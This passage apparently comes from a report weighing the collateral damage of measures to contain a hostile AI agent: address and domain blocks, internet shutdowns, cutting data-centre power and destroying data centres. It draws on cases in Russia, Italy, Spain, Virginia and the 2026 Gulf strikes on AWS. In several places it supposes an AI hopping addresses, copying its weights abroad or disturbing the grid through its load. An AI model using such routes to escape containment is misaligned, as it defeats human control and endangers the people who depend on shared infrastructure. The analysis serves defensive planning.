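Households share addresses too. Many internet providers, especially mobile ones, use network address translation to put multiple subscribers behind one public address. The provider's equipment tells their connections apart by port number, and each address has about 65,000 ports. If every subscriber gets 1,000 of them, about 65 subscribers can share an address. If the freight company's agent hijacks a laptop in one of those homes and a bank blocks the address the attacks come from, the other 64 households can't reach the bank either.

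A domain can also have many users. No-IP, an American company, gives people free names under domains it owns, so they can find a home camera or game server whose address keeps changing. Criminals used these names to direct malware. At the end of June 2014, Microsoft obtained a court order giving it control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains. It meant to block the malicious names and pass on requests for the others, but legitimate names failed as well. No-IP put the number at about four million and said Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the traffic. Microsoft blamed a technical error and gave the domains back within days.

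No-IP then disabled the malicious names itself and said it would have done so immediately if Microsoft had asked. Individual names can be blocked without blocking the whole domain, as Italy did with names under ddns.net, one of No-IP's domains. Sommese and colleagues found that these made up 4.0% of the names Italy blocked.

### Three national blocks

The collateral damage from internet providers' blocks has varied with how well the target could move and how careful the people ordering the block were.

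| Case | Who else lost access | For how long | Was the target stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram in Russia, 2018 | Reportedly hundreds of services | On and off for weeks | No |
| Google Drive in Italy, 2024 | Most of its users in Italy at the worst point | Several hours, and over 12 for some | The block was a mistake |
| Football streams in Spain, 2025–26 | Visitors to over 400,000 domains at a time | During matches | For some viewers |

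Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began blocking the messaging service Telegram on April 16, 2018, after the company refused to give the security services access to users' messages. Telegram moved its traffic to servers rented from Amazon and Google. Users received a new address each time they connected, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian internet disrupted by war with Telegram, Facebook, Amazon and Google warned* (2018). Roskomnadzor responded by blocking whole ranges of Amazon's and Google's addresses.

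Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018) reported that almost 16 million addresses were blocked by April 17, but that many users could still reach Telegram. The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) put the count at almost 18 million nine days later. That is about one in 240 of all IPv4 addresses. The count doesn't measure how many people lost a service, because many of the addresses may have been unused.

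The accounts of harm are more anecdotal. In Human Rights Watch's *Russia’s Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018), a Moscow resident describes being unable to check in for a flight or open Google Search. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of disrupted services, including cinema bookings and a dentist's scanner, but Meduza said it could not verify that the blocks caused the disruptions. Roskomnadzor denied that they did. Telegram was still running when Russia lifted the ban in June 2020.

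Amazon and Google could have closed the accounts Telegram was using without affecting their other customers. Roskomnadzor asked for their help, but its talks with Amazon had made no progress by April 26, according to The Moscow Times. A cloud provider would presumably be more willing to act against an AI that was attacking people, so address blocks would be needed only if a provider refused or couldn't be reached.

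Italy's Piracy Shield, launched in February 2024, lets owners of football rights submit IP addresses and domain names that internet providers must block within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the providers check a request first. Within weeks, the system blocked a Cloudflare address and made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy, according to Sommese and colleagues. No procedure for unblocking existed at the time.

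At 18:56 on October 19, 2024, a rights holder requested a block on a google.com subdomain that Google Drive needs to deliver files. The sports streaming company DAZN had made the request by mistake, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll*. By around nine that evening, Google Drive had almost completely stopped working in Italy, TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder* reports. TorrentFreak estimated that about 20% of Italians still couldn't get to their files twelve hours after the block began. An industry group that represents Google put the figure at 13.5%, according to Apostol's *CCIA Urges EC to Review Italy’s Overreaching Anti-Piracy Measures*.

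Part of the delay came from DNS servers, which kept giving out the false answer they had stored. Removing a block therefore doesn't restore service immediately. Counting names also doesn't measure how many people a block affects. Blocks on names caused only two of the 510 confirmed cases in Sommese and colleagues' count, taken the following June, but blocking a single name had affected millions of people in one evening.

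Spain's blocks are better measured. A Barcelona court allowed the football league, LALIGA, to have internet providers block IP addresses linked to pirated streams, and users began to notice the blocks in February 2025. In *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* (2026), OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, analysed connection tests that volunteers ran between January and June 2026. OONI treated an address as blocked if more than 90% of attempts from a Spanish network failed within an hour while almost none failed from Frankfurt. It then looked up which of 9.2 million domains used that address.

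The blocks affected 554,507 domains at some point, about 6% of those tested. In a typical hour of football, blocking 4 to 20 addresses cut off more than 400,000 domains. Each blocked Cloudflare address served an average of 226 affected domains, and a single address at the web host Squarespace served 18,592. Amazon's blocked addresses served two or three each, because Amazon typically gives customers their own addresses.

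These sites remained available outside Spain, and many of them, such as those of the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo, probably have few Spanish visitors. But the list also includes addresses that programs use to fetch files from Amazon's storage, so software could fail even if its own address wasn't blocked. OONI thinks its figures are too low, since it could detect a block only on an address that a volunteer had tested. Cloudflare paid for part of the work, according to Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad*, though OONI says it reached its findings independently.

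The blocks stopped some users from reaching pirate sites, according to Xataka On's *Spanish Soccer League Ordered ISPs to Block Access to Cloudflare*. In February 2026, LALIGA reportedly obtained orders against two VPN providers, which suggests that other viewers were using VPNs to get around the blocks. OONI didn't measure whether the pirate sites lost viewers.

### A target that keeps moving

Of the 6,630 blocked domain names that Sommese and colleagues could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that Italy had not blocked. Streamers may have moved to escape the block, though websites also change address for ordinary reasons. A study covered in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* found signs that blocking reduced illegal sports streaming, but later figures in TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite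 ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* point to a limited effect on piracy rates.

A hostile AI could probably move between network addresses more freely than the operator of a pirate football stream, because it would need to tell only its own copies where it had gone. The stream's operator has to tell thousands of viewers, so the people blocking the stream can find out too.

If the target keeps moving, the harm to others depends largely on how long each block lasts. Suppose an AI moves to a new address every five minutes and shares each one with 226 other sites, and internet providers block each address immediately. If each block lasts a day, the providers will end up blocking 288 addresses and about 65,000 innocent sites at a time, compared with 12 addresses and about 2,700 sites if each block lasts an hour. These figures assume that no site uses more than one of the addresses. The longer blocks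 achieve little more because the AI has already left, although shorter blocks would let it return to an address sooner.

Spain's providers generally lifted their blocks soon after the match ended. Italy's left most addresses blocked, and Sommese and colleagues found that affected domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average. By then the address may belong to someone new. At least 453 addresses went onto the rental market after Italy blocked them, and 451 of those were still blocked in June 2025.

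The new user of a blocked address may not know why it isn't working, because Italy doesn't publish its list of blocked addresses. A Portuguese hosting company that rented one noticed a problem only when its email stopped reaching Italian customers. The block disrupted 325 domains for 16 days before the company switched to another address, still unaware of the cause. Italy also blocked an address that Telecom Italia used for the page telling people that a site was blocked.

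### Shutting down the whole internet

If copies of an AI were running all over the world, and blocking them one address at a time had failed, governments might consider shutting down the internet. This would stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. In a preliminary analysis for RAND in November 2025, Vermeer asks whether the United States could shut down the internet alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI threatens catastrophe and has spread globally or is about to.

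The first method he considers uses routing. A small group of companies, known as Tier 1 providers, runs the internet's backbone and can reach every other network without paying for the connection. If they all withdrew their route announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Making all of it unreachable would probably require some 200,000 networks to do the same.

For this to stop the AI, the US government would have to gain control of nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once, although most are probably based abroad and nobody publishes a definitive list. The providers would have to halt their traffic quickly, before monitoring systems reversed the change. The AI would also have to be unable to set up its own routes through smaller networks. Vermeer thinks this last assumption may be unrealistic for a highly capable AI.

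He also looks at the digital certificates that a newer version of BGP uses to check announcements. Five regional registries are at the top of that system, so there are few organisations to coerce or compromise. But few networks have adopted it. In an informal 2022 survey, only 15% of respondents had reviewed or tested a trial version.

Shutting down DNS might be easier. At the top of the system, 13 root servers direct queries to the right part of it. Twelve organisations operate them, through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the operators are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The United States would have to control all twelve operators and shut down every copy.

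Even then, other DNS servers would keep giving out stored answers, and Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after a day. An AI that doubled every hour could in principle multiply nearly 17-million-fold in that day. It might not need DNS anyway, because it could save the addresses it uses. Hospital staff are unlikely to know the IP address of the laboratory that tests their blood samples, so this method could easily do more harm to people than to the AI.

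Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to evade, but Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible quickly enough to be useful. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points (buildings where networks connect to one another) and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even with near-unanimous international agreement, thousands of people would have to unplug equipment at hundreds of sites. Satellites and private links between large companies would still carry traffic.

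A partial disconnection is more plausible, because traffic is concentrated. The analysis cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in one county in Virginia. Vermeer believes that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. The disruption would considerably slow an AI that needed to move large files, such as its own weights, but might barely affect one that only needed to send short instructions to existing copies.

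Vermeer concludes that all of these methods would hinder or contain an AI without removing it. The copies would remain on their machines, and people would have to find and delete them without the internet. Cloud engineers normally manage their servers over a network, so a shutdown could also prevent them from pausing a virtual machine or suspending an account. Vermeer suggests using a shutdown after other measures, such as AI tools that hunt the hostile system, have begun to remove it. He also argues that governments that planned together in advance could rely on local and regional action, which would cause less collateral damage than one country acting alone.

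### What national shutdowns have cost

Vermeer warns of massive economic harm from a shutdown, which he says would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of critical infrastructure, among other things. He doesn't estimate the cost. The closest evidence comes from cases where governments or armed groups cut off a single country's internet access.

Egypt's government ordered its internet providers to disconnect the country during the uprising of January 2011. The providers withdrew roughly 3,500 routes, much as Vermeer imagines the Tier 1 providers doing, and most of the country's networks disappeared from the internet within minutes. This was possible because a handful of companies connected Egypt to the rest of the world, and the government had power over all of them.

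Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown lasted five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated its direct cost at $90 million or more, or at least $18 million a day. That figure covers lost telephone and internet business but not the wider losses to tourism, online trade and call centres. Egypt also depended far less on the internet then than most countries do now, so scaling the figure by population would badly underestimate the cost of a shutdown today.

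Network shutdowns cause more than financial harm. In February 2024, during Sudan's civil war, a communications blackout cut people off from the mobile banking app that relatives and donors used to send them money. Volunteers in Khartoum who had been buying food with those donations had to close many of their communal kitchens. The war had already made food scarce, so it is difficult to say how much of the hunger the blackout caused.

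A global shutdown would probably do more harm than many national ones combined. When one country goes offline, banks, cloud providers and aid agencies elsewhere keep working, and some people inside find a way to reach them. Sudanese traders, for example, smuggled in satellite terminals and charged people by the hour to use them, which was useful only because the internet still worked outside Sudan.

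## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

Suppose the freight company's agent has broken into so many servers in one data centre that the engineer no longer trusts them to carry out her commands. She could ask the local electricity company to open a breaker at its substation, which the agent presumably doesn't control. There seems to be no public case of anyone doing this to stop an AI. The best evidence comes from similar events in northern Virginia, where faults on power lines have made many data centres disconnect from the grid at once.

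### Why the servers keep running

Operators design data centres to survive a power cut. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, describes how in its *Incident Review*. When the grid supply fails or its voltage dips, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) immediately switches the servers to batteries. The batteries last long enough to start backup generators, which then take over. Some sites have large UPS units that each supply 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put a 3 or 4 kilowatt unit in every rack. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which supplies the servers while a diesel engine starts.

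This sudden switch from the grid to a data centre's own supply is called a load transfer. If it works, customers don't notice. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an engineer who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services writes that a facility can go through a load transfer without losing a transaction. The agent would keep running too, so whoever is trying to stop it also has to disable the backup supply or wait for its fuel to run out.

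The generators may take a long time to run out of fuel. Operators typically store enough diesel for half a day to a few days, and they can order more unless someone stops the deliveries. A data centre that generates its own electricity from gas may not need the grid at all. The wait gives the hospital time to move its booking system to another site, but it also lets the agent copy itself elsewhere. Cutting the network connection would trap the agent but make the hospital's move much harder. Moving innocent customers out also prolongs the wait, because generators burn less fuel when they supply fewer servers. If half the load leaves, fuel for two days may last nearly four.

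Disabling the backup power is faster, but somebody usually has to be in the building to do it. Many computer rooms have an emergency switch, intended mainly for fires, that disconnects both the batteries and the grid supply. If each rack has its own battery, staff may have to switch off the rack batteries separately. But a technician who can reach the emergency switch can probably also unplug a single rack or server, which harms far fewer customers. Cutting power to the whole building therefore makes most sense when nobody can tell which servers the agent controls.

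Switching off the cooling would also stop the servers, because they shut down when they overheat. This is slower than cutting the electricity, affects every server in the room and may damage the hardware.

After a complete power cut, the agent's programs may start again when the electricity returns, so responders need to isolate or wipe the machines before restoring power. The cut may also cause other customers to lose stored files, as Cidon and colleagues warned.

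### What a utility can switch off

A utility delivers electricity to a connection point and generally has no switch beyond it. The freight company, the hospital and every other customer in the building may share that connection, and the utility doesn't know which servers belong to whom.

A single grid connection can supply tens of megawatts to data centres. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, reports that the northern Virginia data centres that left the grid on July 10, 2024 had about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations. Each point lost between 2 and 85 MW, with an average of about 25 MW. That average is enough for 50,000 ordinary servers if each draws 500 watts and cooling uses no power. With 20 workloads on each server, disconnecting one such point to stop three virtual machines would put a million workloads on backup power.

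A substation in that event supplied about two of these points on average, so switching off a whole substation could affect a second data centre and any homes or shops on the same supply. The utility can avoid this if each building has its own breaker. But a large data centre may be connected to two substations so that it can survive the loss of one, and the utility then has to disconnect it from both.

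Opening the utility's breakers doesn't guarantee that the line is dead. When a line failed in Virginia in July 2026, one data centre fed electricity back into the fault three times, according to the utility Dominion Energy's preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, published with Wharton (2026).

### What happened in northern Virginia

When data centres move to backup power, power stations are generating more electricity than the grid's remaining customers are using. They can't reduce their output instantly, so the surplus energy makes their generators spin faster. This raises the grid's frequency, the number of times per second that its alternating current completes a cycle. The normal frequency in North America is 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines and equipment that supports the voltage under heavy load is still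 switched on.

The 2024 event began at about seven in the evening, when a lightning arrester (a device that protects a line from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic controls disconnected it and then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, because many faults clear by themselves. This one didn't, so the voltage at nearby data centres dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

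A data centre can usually get through a brief voltage dip on its batteries and then return to the grid. But NERC found that the controls at some data centres typically switched them to backup power after three dips in a minute and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The utility's equipment hadn't disconnected any of it. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down.

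A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW of demand, according to PJM, the area's grid operator. The largest event began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, after a wire pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 MW, to switch as well, even though the grid had suffered no new damage.

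| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that moved to backup power | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Recovery of the grid | Frequency back to 60.0 Hz in about four minutes | PJM's control error back within limits in nine minutes |
| Return of the load | Most of it after hours | Within about 30 minutes |

(The two waves in 2026 add up to more than 3,800 MW. Some data centres may have returned before others left, or Dominion and PJM may have measured differently.)

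The grid withstood the sudden loss of load in 2026. PJM's overall load fell by only 3.8%, Utility Dive reports. Its area control error, which measures the imbalance between supply and demand, rose to 3,928 MW. Operators cut generation and brought the error back within limits in nine minutes, although the rules allow 30. Automatic controls and operators also lowered the voltage, mainly by switching off capacitor banks.

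Other customers noticed little. A personal blog post, kilovar1959's *Three Points on One Interconnection*, relays a Reuters report that people in northern Virginia had flickering lights and noisy air conditioners. Sensors in homes as far away as Chicago picked up the disturbance. There seems to be no public report of anyone losing computing service, though PJM and Dominion would not necessarily know if they had.

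PJM's account of the danger has changed. In August it said the grid had experienced no significant reliability impacts. In November, while asking regulators for stricter rules, PJM (2026) said the transfers had "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid." Both statements can be true, since a grid can survive something that would have been dangerous under worse conditions, but PJM had a reason to stress the danger in November.

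### How far the frequency rises

The swing equation gives the speed at which the frequency begins to rise. The generators' spinning parts store kinetic energy E, which is proportional to the square of their speed and therefore of the frequency. If the grid suddenly loses a load ΔP, the surplus power goes into that store, and the frequency f begins to rise from its starting value f₀ at the rate

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2E).

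Engineers usually write E as H × S, where S is the total capacity of the running generators and H is the number of seconds their stored energy could supply that capacity. Northern Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a network of grids that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada and shares one frequency. Suppose, in round numbers, that it had 400,000 MW of generators running with an H of four seconds. E would then be 1.6 million megawatt-seconds, and losing 3,800 MW would raise the frequency by about 0.07 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency would reach the recorded 60.092 Hz in about 1.3 seconds. The data centres didn't all leave the grid at the same instant, so the real rise was presumably slower.

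The frequency doesn't keep rising at that rate because automatic controls called governors reduce the generators' output. A simpler relation covers the total change:

Δf = ΔP / β,

where β is the grid's frequency response, the number of megawatts that it takes to move the frequency by 1 Hz.

If the frequency was exactly 60 Hz before the 2024 event, it rose by 0.047 Hz, which makes β about 32,000 MW per hertz. The same calculation for 2026, with 3,800 MW and a rise of 0.092 Hz, gives about 41,000. The grid may have resisted the second shock better, but the difference could also come from the starting frequency, which normally varies by a few hundredths of a hertz. NERC and PJM gave figures for the peaks but showed the starting values only in charts. If the frequency had started at 59.98 Hz in 2026, the rise would have been 0.112 Hz and β about 34,000. The 2024 figure is even less certain,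 because an error of 0.02 Hz in the starting value could make β anything from about 22,000 to 56,000.

It is also not certain how much load had disconnected when the frequency peaked in 2026. PJM recorded a drop of 3,779 MW by 7:56:45, but Dominion logged the second wave at 7:57:40. If only the first 2,970 MW had disconnected by the time of the peak, β would be about 32,000, almost the same as in 2024. The trace that kilovar1959 published shows the frequency jumping immediately after the line failed, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

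A β of 32,000 MW/Hz is good enough for a rough estimate of how a strike would affect the grid's frequency. Disconnecting one 25 MW data centre would raise it by less than a thousandth of a hertz, which nobody would notice. Even disconnecting a 1,000 MW campus would raise it by only about 0.03 Hz. On a grid this large, the effect on frequency is therefore no reason to avoid disconnecting one data centre, and the harm to its co-tenants is the greater concern.

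Voltage is harder to predict because it depends on the local lines and equipment. The Eastern Interconnection's size does little to steady the voltage in one county, and voltage caused the second group of data centres to disconnect in 2026. No simple formula predicts how many neighbours would also switch to backup power when a campus is disconnected, because their equipment may not react until the voltage crosses a set level.

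### A planned cut can be gentler

A planned disconnection has some advantages over an accident. The Virginia transfers began with short circuits, which pulled down the voltage across the surrounding area. Opening a breaker doesn't cause such a dip, so neighbouring data centres have less reason to switch to backup power. PJM's operators can also reduce generation and switch off some capacitor banks beforehand.

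Responders could disconnect a large cluster from the grid in steps. Removing 3,000 MW in 30 steps of 100 MW, with five minutes between steps for the voltage to settle, would take almost two and a half hours. Even against a fast-moving AI, this delay would matter little unless technicians were ready to shut off the backup generators at the same time, because the generators would otherwise keep the AI running for many hours.

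Reconnecting the data centres requires the same care. NERC warns that large loads can disturb the grid if they all reconnect at once, because power stations then have to increase their output just as suddenly. Reconnection didn't cause significant problems in 2024, but after a strike operators might have to bring back dozens of sites, some with generators nearly out of fuel.

Load transfers can also harm customers whose data centres nobody meant to touch. If 60 sites move to backup power and each has a 1% chance that its backup fails, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of them loses power. (The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the failures are independent.)

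### Smaller grids, larger losses and a chosen moment

A smaller grid has less spinning machinery and fewer generators that can adjust their output. On a grid with a tenth of the stored energy and frequency response assumed above, losing 3,800 MW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.7 Hz in the first second, and by roughly 1.2 Hz in total if the simple relation still held. At 61.2 Hz, some generators may disconnect to protect themselves. If too many do, the surplus becomes a shortage, and the grid may have to cut off homes and hospitals to stop the frequency from falling. Losing the 1,500 MW of demand that was lost in 2024 would raise the frequency on such a grid by almost half a hertz.

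Texas has a separate grid, run by ERCOT, so a shock there can't spread across the whole eastern half of the continent. According to POWER Magazine, when ERCOT's planners doubt a data centre's settings, they pessimistically assume that it will disconnect if voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds or longer, and that it won't reconnect during the period they simulate. All six voltage dips in Virginia in 2024 would have met that test. POWER Magazine also reports that, according to NERC's latest annual review, ERCOT's count of such events has risen since 2023.

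Losses of load could also grow on the Eastern Interconnection. PJM already supplies around 10,000 MW to data centres and similar sites that use at least 50 MW each, and it forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. About 3,800 MW of this load disconnected in July 2026. If the same proportion disconnected after that growth, PJM would lose about 15,000 MW of load, and the frequency would rise by nearly half a hertz even on today's large grid. The projection is crude because most of the new sites may be outside northern Virginia and wouldn't experience the same voltage dip.

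A hostile party could wait until the grid is vulnerable, whereas an accident would happen at such a time only by chance. On a mild night when demand is low, fewer generators may be running, so E is smaller, and some of those may already be at their minimum output and unable to reduce it. A line that is out of service for repairs would make the local voltage harder to control.

A hostile AI with thousands of GPUs might be able to disturb the grid just by starting and stopping its own calculations, which would make the data centre's demand jump up and down. NERC has reported large oscillations in demand from computing sites within seconds, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. Those were not hostile acts, and there seems to be no public case of an AI doing this deliberately. If one did, leaving the data centre connected to the grid could be riskier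 than cutting it off, and moving it to backup power would at least confine the disturbance to the building.

### New rules for data centres

Until recently, NERC's standards applied to the companies that generate and carry electricity, but not to the data centres that use it. After a milder warning in September 2025, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on May 4, 2026, and asked for replies by August 3. The alert listed essential actions for the companies that plan and operate the grid, including collecting data centres' UPS settings, the voltage and delay at which each site reconnects, and how quickly its demand can rise or fall. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes the alert as one of the interim steps towards mandatory standards.

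On July 16, six days before the largest transfer, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made NERC's voluntary timetable compulsory. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) required the first standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027.

NERC met the first deadline early. NERC (2026) opened its draft standards for comment until September 18. They cover how data centres connect to the grid, what information they give grid operators, and how they coordinate their protective equipment with the grid. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the drafts had passed their final ballot by mid-October. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load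 Reliability Requirements*. The standards need FERC's approval before they become binding.

The proposed reliability standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The connection points that lost load in 2024 averaged half that size. Some may have belonged to larger sites, but others may be too small for the standards to cover. Many small sites that react in the same way can still disturb the grid as much as one large site.

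These first standards also don't include a ride-through requirement, which would set the dips a data centre must tolerate without leaving the grid. NERC expects to add one in 2027. ERCOT's ride-through rule took effect on August 1, 2026, and Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends ERCOT's rule as a baseline for wider requirements.

PJM doesn't want to wait for NERC. PJM's *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), a draft from September, uses the same thresholds of 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. On November 16, PJM asked FERC to let its ride-through rules take effect on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, while existing ones would have at least a year. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centres had been following them.

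Ride-through rules would make cutting power to a hostile AI safer for everyone else, because neighbouring data centres would be less likely to leave the grid. The rules would do little to make the cut more effective, since the AI's own data centre would still have its batteries and generators. The settings that NERC wants grid companies to collect may be more useful to the engineer. PJM could use them to estimate, before she cuts the power, which other sites would switch to backup power and whether they would return to the grid automatically or need someone to reconnect them.

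## Destroying data centres or their electronics

If nobody can stop the freight company's agent through software, the network or the electricity supply, a government might consider destroying the building it runs in. No government seems to have done this to an AI. The closest evidence comes from war, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Several banks and a taxi app there then had outages. Iran wasn't trying to contain a hostile AI and made no visible effort to spare other customers, so a strike planned to spare them might do less harm.

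### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. AWS's cloud region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three availability zones, numbered 1 to 3. At about 16:30 local time on March 1, objects struck a data centre in zone 2 and started a fire, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). Firefighters shut off the grid supply and the generators while they put out the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

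About 18 hours after the first impact, AWS announced that zone 3 had lost power too. Nobody could start a new virtual machine anywhere in the region, although those already running in zone 1 should have been safe. In neighbouring Bahrain, a drone that came down near another AWS data centre cut the power to one zone.

AWS took nearly 36 hours to blame drones, according to The Stack. Its statement, which the outage tracker Pingoru copied in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describes direct hits on two UAE sites, with structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

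The drones may have destroyed few servers directly. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarises an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At the worst-hit site, 14 racks of servers were out of service and five more had some damage. Water had also got into the building and the cooling had failed. A second site had an indirect hit and a small fire, which doesn't quite match AWS's public account of two direct hits. If a rack holds 20 servers, 14 racks are 280 servers, but everyone else with servers in the building needed the same power and cooling.

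### Who lost service, and for how long

The outage disrupted virtual machines, file storage, databases and the console customers use to manage them. Several large UAE banks, including Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, had trouble with their apps or phone banking. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* says the AWS damage may not have caused all of these problems. However, The Stack reports that an unnamed source told Reuters the outage had affected financial institutions that rely on AWS.

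The payment companies Hubpay and Alaan also reported outages, and Careem, which provides taxis and food deliveries, went down. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, found the disruption localised and limited, and most of the publicly named customers are in the Gulf. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, calls the disruption global, which seems too strong.

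Some of the harm fell on customers of companies that relied on the data centres. Securiti, which sells software for managing personal data, lost its UAE services, including the database where its clients record people's consent. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) reports that clusters Red Hat ran for customers in the region were degraded. By March 2, the company was telling those customers to rebuild from backups in another region, ideally in Europe.

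AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew from hours to a day, and then to months.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Two zones down; no new virtual machines | One zone without power |
| March 17 | A second zone still not fully working; AWS rationing storage | AWS advising customers to leave |
| April 30 | 37 services disrupted; recovery expected to take several months | Offline since a second zone failed in April |
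| September 15 | Data held only in zone 2 beyond recovery; work continuing on zones 1 and 3 | All data held only in the region beyond recovery |

Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports the September losses, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) gives the figure of 37 services. In late October AWS was still replacing the UAE equipment, and its next update on Bahrain was not due until early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

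Most customers avoided permanent data loss. Careem moved to another region overnight and said the next day that it had fully recovered. In Bahrain, AWS began advising customers to leave the region after the first zone failed in March, and most left before the region went offline in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The customers who permanently lost data had no copy outside the affected sites.

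Bombing a data centre might not stop a hostile AI that has a copy of its weights in another country, because the AI could recover the same way Careem did. A clinic that kept its records in one zone couldn't. A month's warning would give the clinic time to copy its records elsewhere, but it would also give the AI time to prepare.

Some customers may not have been free to move. Christian points out that government agencies, banks and healthcare providers often have to keep their data inside the country. AWS has only one region in the UAE, so these customers had to either wait or break rules that a hostile AI would ignore.

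### Why the spare zones didn't help

If each of a region's three zones were down 0.1% of the time and their failures were independent, at least two would be down together for about 90 seconds a year. In the UAE, two zones were down together for weeks.

The same attacker caused both failures, so they weren't independent. Chan reports that AWS keeps all the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. That is far enough apart for a fire or a burst pipe to affect only one, but drones that have already crossed the Gulf can easily fly the extra distance to another.

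When two zones fail, the third may also be too small to take over their work. If each zone normally runs at 60% of its capacity and one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at 90%. If two fail, the last one would have to run at 180%. Customers could avoid this only by leaving every zone two-thirds empty all year, which would be a very expensive precaution against an event that had never happened before.

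Stored data has a similar problem. Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when two copies agree on it, because otherwise the copies could end up with different data. If two zones are lost, the remaining copy can't form a majority, so the database may refuse changes even though its data is intact. Some storage systems save space by splitting each file into pieces across the zones and need the pieces from any two zones to rebuild it, so they can't recover the file from one surviving zone.

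The recovery in the UAE fits this explanation. By March 3, customers could save and read new files, but AWS said it couldn't fully restore access to older ones without repairing the damaged sites. AWS also had to repair database partitions before it could provide more virtual machines, according to updates in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026). Even in zone 1, which no drone had hit, some services failed because they depended on the other two zones. This kind of software cascade also occurs in ordinary outages.

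AWS was telling all customers to move out of the region, but the outage had impaired the backup service that could help them do so. AWS made repairing that service a priority and, where it could, switched off the automatic deletion of old backups. This simple precaution kept routine clean-ups from deleting customers' last good copies, and responders could take it before a planned strike.

AWS's Bahrain region could keep running without one zone, but not without two. After the first zone lost power in March, engineers restored the controls for virtual machines in the other zones within the day, and AWS told customers they could start replacements there, as the design intended, according to a separate notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). But the attacks continued. AWS reported another disruption on March 24 (Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted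 after drone attacks* (2026)). On April 1, Iran struck an AWS facility and caused a fire, which Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). With a second zone disrupted, the whole region went offline.

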